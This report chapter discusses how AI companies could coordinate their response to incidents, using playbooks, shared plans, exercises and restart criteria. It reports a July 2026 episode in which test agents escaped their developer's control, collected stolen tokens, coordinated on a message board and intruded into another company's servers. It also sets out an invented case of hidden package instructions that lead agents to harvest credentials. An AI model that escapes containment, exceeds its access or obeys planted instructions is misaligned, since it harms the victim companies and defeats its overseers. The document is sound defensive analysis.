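Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to define when an AI incident needs an international response. Their flowchart has eight criteria, starting with whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether existing rules exclude that kind of incident, as with military use. Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of the developer's control trigger escalation at once, even if nobody has yet been hurt. For other incidents, the criteria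 cover shared causes, the type and severity of harm, the need for help from abroad, irreversible damage in other countries, and near misses.

The researchers applied the flowchart to ten incidents and variations on them. Five warranted international coordination, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three needed no international response. The flowchart worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It worked less well for harms that build up slowly, such as the psychological effects of chatbots, but those rarely need a response within hours.

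Gomez and colleagues criticise both SB 53 and the EU AI Act for mostly waiting until harm has occurred. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or discover that its weights have been stolen, without learning whether harm followed. They describe SB 53 as covering weight thefts that lead only to property damage, but the statute requires death or bodily injury. They also object that SB 53 considers each incident separately. Their flowchart would treat incidents with a common cause as one, which would have suited the faulty exercise at Irregular that affected several developers.

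The July intrusion would probably have reached the immediate trigger on 5 July, since OpenAI had lost control of agents inside its own network, though the one loss-of-control case among the ten incidents received only an alert. A bigger difficulty is that no international body has the job of receiving such an alert and acting on it. For smallpox, by contrast, international health rules require countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor and has a common reporting format, but both are for comparing incidents, not responding to them.

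China has planned for AI emergencies at home in some detail. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-phase system that the country already uses for floods and epidemics: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI, set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

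The guidelines are not binding, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped. But Chinese authorities have shown they can act quickly. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw might delete users' emails and important data. An American agency could issue a similar warning but would find it harder to control what companies install.

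Contact between the United States and China is much less developed than either country's domestic arrangements. In 2015 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for problems with urgent cybercrime requests, though it is unclear whether anyone would answer it today. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but did not set up an emergency channel. Developers from both countries signed the Seoul commitments that year, but the commitments don't oblige them to answer one another's calls.

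The best-documented exchange about a shared flaw concerned the 2025 jailbreaks, when CERT/CC waited three weeks for DeepSeek's reply, though DeepSeek might have answered faster in an emergency. An American developer that found its agents inside a Chinese company's servers would probably do best to contact the victim directly and copy in CNCERT. It could send the stolen credentials and the times of access, which the victim would need immediately, and leave out any model details its own government might not want it to share.

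## A shared playbook and how to rehearse it

A developer that finds its agents inside another company's servers has to decide whom to call while the agents are still running. Companies can settle such questions beforehand in a playbook, a written plan that sets out who does what and in what order. Most plans that AI companies have described publicly cover only their own staff.

### Why companies underprepare

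A company that prepares well pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose keeping trained responders on duty every night costs a developer $2 million a year, saves it $1 million in expected damage, and saves five other companies $500,000 each. The developer loses $1 million by doing this alone. If all six did it, each would pay $2 million and save $3.5 million.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam applies this kind of reasoning to AI and argues that developers concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what they would do together when prevention fails. Managers also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise trigger limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors, and a badly chosen one either causes false alarms or lets harm build up unnoticed.

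Being the first to disclose an incident can also hurt a company. Thirty-six experts from governments, companies and elsewhere discussed serious AI incidents in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, they thought companies had too little incentive to disclose incidents, because disclosure brings bad publicity, lawsuits and attention from regulators. In July 2026, Anthropic published its own incidents nine days after OpenAI had taken the first round of criticism, which was probably easier than going first. If every company had already promised to warn victims within an hour, a prompt warning would look less like an admission of fault.

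Many organisations have response plans, but The Future Society says this capacity exists "on paper only". Staff may never have practised the plan, or may have trained so long ago that they have forgotten it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a major incident. That is useful, but companies also need a plan for the hours before one.

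### Exchanging plans in advance

Mengesha proposes that companies show one another their "if-then" plans before an incident. Each plan would name a trigger, the action that follows and the resources set aside for it. Northlake, the invented developer from earlier examples, might write: "If two outside organisations find the same Northlake hostname in their logs, our duty lead will search for it within an hour and pause any matching session. One responder and one engineer are available at all hours."

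A public authority would keep these plans in a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would file their responses in the same format. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps, such as three companies relying on the same forensic firm, or two companies each waiting for the other to call.

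Commercial secrecy is the obvious objection. How serious it is depends on which part of the plan a competitor sees.

| Part of the plan | What it could reveal | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty phone numbers and deputies | Very little, though pranksters could misuse them | Every participating company |
| The evidence a company will act on, and how soon | Roughly how cautious it is | Every participating company |
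| Services it might switch off | Which products and customers it puts first | The coordinator, and customers who depend on those services |
| Spare staff and computing power | How stretched the company is | The coordinator |
| Exact settings of its monitors | How an attacker could avoid them | Nobody outside the company |

Competitors mostly need the least sensitive parts. Mengesha similarly suggests tiered access, in which many people could read the scenarios but only relevant companies and the authority could read the responses. Limiting access this way also reduces the antitrust problem of showing rivals a company's future plans, though lawyers would still need to check what each tier contained.

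A company could file an impressive plan it can't carry out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to government contracts, and making companies forfeit a bond if they fail to act when the conditions that trigger their plan are met. The bond could backfire by giving companies a reason to choose conditions that are almost never met. Plaintiffs could also use an unfulfilled plan as evidence of negligence. An unannounced drill would be a cheaper way to find out whether a plan works.

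The registry could start small. The minimum Mengesha describes is a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), the three leading developers were already working together on safety measures in September. They could begin by exchanging one page each on a single scenario, such as runaway agents with stolen credentials, and invite a hosting company to join.

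### Which existing plans reach other companies

The closest thing to a shared plan is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in January 2025. It explains what companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an incident and how CISA may pass that information on. CISA drew on two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. The exercises aimed to find out what information to share and how companies and governments should work together, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

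Microsoft hosted the first exercise in June 2024. CISA kept the scenario secret, as is usual, but an official told Axios that it explored "threats we are seeing now" (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). In 2024, those threats did not include hundreds of agents breaking into a company by themselves. CISA named OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the participants, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or Hugging Face.

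CISA's playbook supports coordination between companies, but mainly through the agency. It doesn't require a developer to answer a competitor's call, and it sets no deadlines for action. Its value also depends on CISA, whose role is uncertain.

Under OpenAI's new internal plan, when monitors page staff about agents' behaviour, the staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building software to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

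OpenAI is still writing the triggers for escalation, which will include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security. It will also specify who can pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Of these steps, only notifying affected parties directly involves other companies, and the published plan sets no deadline for it.

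Another approach, proposed informally, divides the first 72 hours by task. The developer preserves evidence for six hours, outside experts check its explanation during the rest of the first day, and officials then decide on wider measures. This sensibly keeps a developer from being the only judge of its own incident. But officials wouldn't consider warning similar developers until the second day, which is too late for an intrusion as fast as July's. Victims and companies with the same weakness should be warned before the experts arrive.

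The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in May 2026 that the field was still in the early stages of building these mechanisms. No public plan combines CISA's reach with OpenAI's deadlines.

### The first 24 hours of an invented incident

Suppose Northlake sells agents that write and test software. On Saturday at 02:00 UTC, a monitor flags an agent that has used somebody else's tokens to log in to Packhouse, the invented hosting company. Northlake's duty lead concludes that a criminal has hijacked one customer's account.

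This is wrong. Someone has hidden instructions in a public software package, and Northlake's agents start collecting credentials when they install it. Dozens of innocent customers' agents are involved, and some are also using stolen credentials at Ternbridge, a competitor that builds models and rents out computers.

The table gives one possible plan, with times counted in hours and minutes from the first alert.

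| Time | Decision | Who decides | Message | Action | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Pause the agent? | Northlake's duty lead | An alert to Northlake's security and safety staff | Pause every agent in the account and save the logs | Call the deputy after 10 minutes; software pauses the agents after 30 |
| 0:30 | Warn Packhouse before knowing the cause? | Northlake's duty lead | "Someone is using two of your tokens. We suspect one hijacked account." | Packhouse revokes the tokens and searches its logs | Call Packhouse's second contact after 15 minutes, then block Northlake's agents from Packhouse |
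| 2:00 | Is the incident over? | Either company's duty lead can say no | Packhouse reports five more stolen tokens, all used since 0:30 | Northlake searches every customer's account | Treat the incident as continuing |
| 2:15 | Withdraw the first diagnosis? | Northlake's duty lead | "Correction: this is not one hijacked account. We don't yet know the cause." | Packhouse widens its search | Phone anyone who hasn't acknowledged the correction |
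| 3:00 | Switch off a feature? | Northlake's duty lead for four hours, then the executive on call | A notice to customers with the time of the next update | Stop all Northlake's agents from installing packages, and pause those that already have the bad one | The duty lead renews the stop every hour |
| 3:10 | Warn Ternbridge? | Northlake's duty lead, using a template lawyers have approved | The credentials, times and name of the package | Ternbridge revokes the credentials and checks its own agents | Ask a coordinator to find someone, and ask the package registry to remove the package |
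| 6:00 | Notify customers and authorities? | Each company, for its own customers and legal duties | What happened and which passwords to change | Send the notices and restore the wrongly suspended account | The duty lead tells victims the facts; a second lawyer handles official reports |
| 12:00 | Hand over to a new team? | The outgoing duty leads | Known facts, open questions and promises made | A new investigator checks the diagnosis from the original logs | The outgoing lead stays until someone takes over |
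| 24:00 | Restart the feature? | A senior safety manager who doesn't run the product | Evidence of the repair, sent to Packhouse and Ternbridge | Turn package installation back on for 1% of agents | Keep those agents blocked from any company that hasn't replied |

Northlake's first warning is useful even though its explanation is wrong, because Packhouse can revoke the two tokens anyway. The mistake would do more damage if Northlake told Packhouse that the incident was over. Packhouse's logs show that it isn't, so the plan lets Packhouse keep the incident open even if Northlake disagrees.

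The innocent customer loses access for up to six hours. Northlake could restore the account sooner, but only after checking that the customer's agents no longer have the bad package. It should also tell the customer plainly that its suspicion was mistaken, especially if it has named the customer to anyone else.

Most of the fallbacks end with a step the caller can take alone. If Packhouse doesn't answer, Northlake can stop its own agents from reaching Packhouse. If Ternbridge doesn't answer, removing the package from the registry protects Ternbridge's agents from new infections. Somebody still has to keep calling Ternbridge, because removing the package doesn't cancel the credentials already stolen from its customers.

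Northlake gives Ternbridge the facts but doesn't ask whether Ternbridge will stop its own agents. The companies keep that decision separate for legal reasons, and also because Ternbridge's agents may install packages differently and so may not have the weakness.

### When to restart

Banks have thought more than AI companies have about what to do when a supplier suffers a cyberattack. Customers disconnect from the supplier to protect themselves, and later have to decide when it is safe to reconnect. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), an American trade body, has developed protocols for this. In its report on a November 2025 exercise, SIFMA (2026) recommends that firms reconnect based on evidence and require clear attestations and forensic findings from the supplier.

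For AI companies, this separates two decisions. Northlake decides when to restart its agents, and Packhouse and Ternbridge each decide when to let them back in. Before Northlake restarts, it should be able to show that:

- its explanation accounts for the activity in all three companies' logs, including anything that happened after the first pause;
- agents on a rebuilt system ignore the hidden instructions, including several reworded versions;
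- the companies that issued the stolen credentials have confirmed that they no longer work;
- none of the three companies has seen matching activity for 12 hours;
- someone will watch the first agents live and can stop them immediately.

The 12-hour quiet period is a suggestion, and it doesn't prove much by itself because agents that are switched off will be quiet anyway. The live restart is a better test. If the agents then do anything Northlake can't explain, Northlake should stop them and begin the 12 hours again.

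### What the plan would have changed in July 2026

The same plan can be applied, with hindsight, to OpenAI's chronology. The estimates in the table depend on staff following the plan, an optimistic assumption for a holiday weekend.

| Delay | Length | Where the problem lay | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the alert of 27 June to the security incident of 5 July | 8 days | Inside OpenAI | Most of the 8 days, if staff had paused the test |
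| From the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the first leak from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July | 3 days 4½ hours | Inside OpenAI | Possibly enough to prevent the intrusion |
| From the first agent command on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July to the intrusion's end on 13 July | About 2 days | Inside both companies | Perhaps a day, with a call on Saturday night |
| From Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July to the match on 20 July | 4 days | Between the companies | 3 to 4 days, if Hugging Face had already noticed the hostname |
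| From the alert of 19 July to the first stops | 5 hours 34 minutes | Inside OpenAI | 4½ to 5 hours |
| From the match on 20 July to the last model shutdown on 29 July | 9 days | Inside OpenAI | Little, without a better record of where the models were |

Under the 30-minute rule, responders would have had to pause the test on 27 June unless they could conclusively determine that the alert was false. They might still have dismissed the alert because they expected such behaviour in a hacking test. OpenAI's planned trigger for unauthorised coordination between agents would make the alert harder to dismiss, but the company chose that trigger after learning what the message board had led to.

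Insisting on an explanation before the restart would probably have brought the message board to the leaders' attention, but a trial run lasting an afternoon could have given OpenAI false confidence in its repair. After the agents' failed attempts to get out on 6 July, about 35 hours passed before one succeeded.

Live monitoring after the restart would have been more reliable. OpenAI could have stopped the tests when the agents reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, 76½ hours before the agents obtained data from Hugging Face's production server. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI built the system knowing which behaviour it had missed.

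OpenAI also had one good chance to warn Hugging Face early. At 09:41 on 10 July, agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on their message board. If someone at OpenAI had been reading the board, they could have given Hugging Face almost 19 hours to revoke the tokens before its production server leaked data. But they would presumably also have stopped the agents, which would have helped more.

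If Hugging Face's alarms had reached someone on Saturday, and that person had spotted OpenAI's hostname, a phone call to OpenAI could have ended the intrusion before agents downloaded the private code repositories early on Monday. Without a recognisable hostname, a list of duty numbers would only have given Hugging Face people to ask.

The 30-minute rule would have had its clearest effect on 19 July. If notifying staff and investigating had each taken up to half an hour, OpenAI would have paused the tests by 13:03. The agents did not read the company's stored secrets until 14:43 or create a new administrator account until 16:48. Staff would still have needed to work out which tests to pause, and OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. It would have been reasonable to pause everything that used the package server.

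OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert to recognise its part in the intrusion. A better exchange with Hugging Face after its disclosure could have shortened this by at most four days, and by then the damage to Hugging Face was done. Most of the remaining delay came from OpenAI failing to recognise what its staff and monitors had detected. A shared plan might have helped the smaller victims more, since a rule to warn every owner of a stolen credential would have covered the Organization 1 user.

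### How to rehearse

Financial firms have rehearsed together for years, and their results show which problems exercises can fix. On 9 November 2018, 29 firms and the British financial authorities responded in real time to a simulated cyberattack, using shared conference calls. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) reports that they agreed on public statements in under an hour, having fixed weaknesses found in an exercise two years earlier.

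They coordinated less well on practical work. Firms differed widely in how willing they were to suspend services when they couldn't trust their systems, and they stored data in such different ways that they struggled to take over a paralysed bank's work. AI companies are likely to have both problems. Each company could privately tell a coordinator at what point it would shut down the same hypothetical service, and the coordinator could share the range of answers without naming the companies.

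By 2024 the British exercise had become much more ambitious. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes a simulated infrastructure failure that required the whole financial sector to shut down and restart.

SIFMA's American exercise series, Quantum Dawn, began in 2011. In November 2025, about 1,000 people took part in a scenario that combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable and a ransomware attack on a fictional clearing house. Participants' confidence was a poor measure of their readiness. Nearly two-thirds were highly confident that their organisation could respond to several crises at once, but only 35% reported that essential staff had credentials to enter restricted areas. After 14 years of exercises, SIFMA was still planning a global contact directory or emergency notification system, so AI companies shouldn't assume that exercises alone will produce a contact list.

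Email caused problems in another 2025 exercise, which simulated the failure of a member of several clearing houses. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026) explains that the clearing houses' different procedures and communication conventions made it harder for their members to take part in auctions. The organisers recommended a common file format and less reliance on email.

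Competitors can agree on a procedure even if they work very differently. *Cross-border emergency coordination and communications using social media* (Simon, Aharonson-Daniel and colleagues, 2015) describes how experts from Israel and Jordan wrote a joint earthquake plan. The researchers used a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals in successive rounds until they agree or stop changing their minds. After two rounds, the 28 experts had reached the 75% agreement target on 26 of 30 topics. This shows that people with different protocols can agree on a text, but it doesn't show how fast they would respond in an earthquake. AI companies could use the same method for their playbook and adopt the parts they agree on without waiting for the rest.

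In *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), Tomer Simon, who worked on that procedure and is now at Microsoft Security, compares the 2026 agents with people in disasters. He points out that a group can coordinate well while acting on a false belief. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to satisfy an inspection of their records that was never going to happen. Human responders can make the same kind of mistake, so an exercise should include a convincing wrong diagnosis and reward the team that abandons it quickly.

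A useful AI exercise could begin at an unannounced hour on a weekend. Organisers would plant harmless decoy tokens and a fake hostname in two companies' logs, and give each company half of the information. One duty lead would be unreachable. Organisers would also send a third company a false alarm to test whether it would shut down something valuable unnecessarily. Hosting companies and testing firms should join the developers, because nobody could have rehearsed the July intrusion realistically without them.

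Four times would tell the companies most of what they need to know. The targets below are suggestions.

| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | The caller first dials | Someone with authority to act has checked who is calling | 15 minutes |
| Matching evidence | The recipient gets the indicators | It correctly says whether they appear in its logs | 1 hour |
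| Containing the incident | The companies confirm a match | The affected agents have stopped and the stolen credentials no longer work | 2 hours |
| Correcting a false alarm | Evidence first contradicts the diagnosis | Everyone warned has acknowledged the correction and reversed any unnecessary stop | 1 hour |

The first three targets add up to 3 hours and 15 minutes, about a quarter of the time the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. Organisers should also count wrong matches and unnecessary shutdowns, or teams will learn to be fast and careless.

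Phone tests take little enough effort to run every month. If each of six companies has a 90% chance of answering within 15 minutes, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each also has a deputy who is equally likely to answer, the chance of reaching all six rises to about 94%. The improvement would be smaller on a public holiday, when the lead and the deputy may both be away.

Companies could publish the median and slowest response times without naming anyone, and show their own results privately to large customers and insurers. A developer that answered its phone at night could then benefit commercially, which would offset part of the cost of keeping people on duty.
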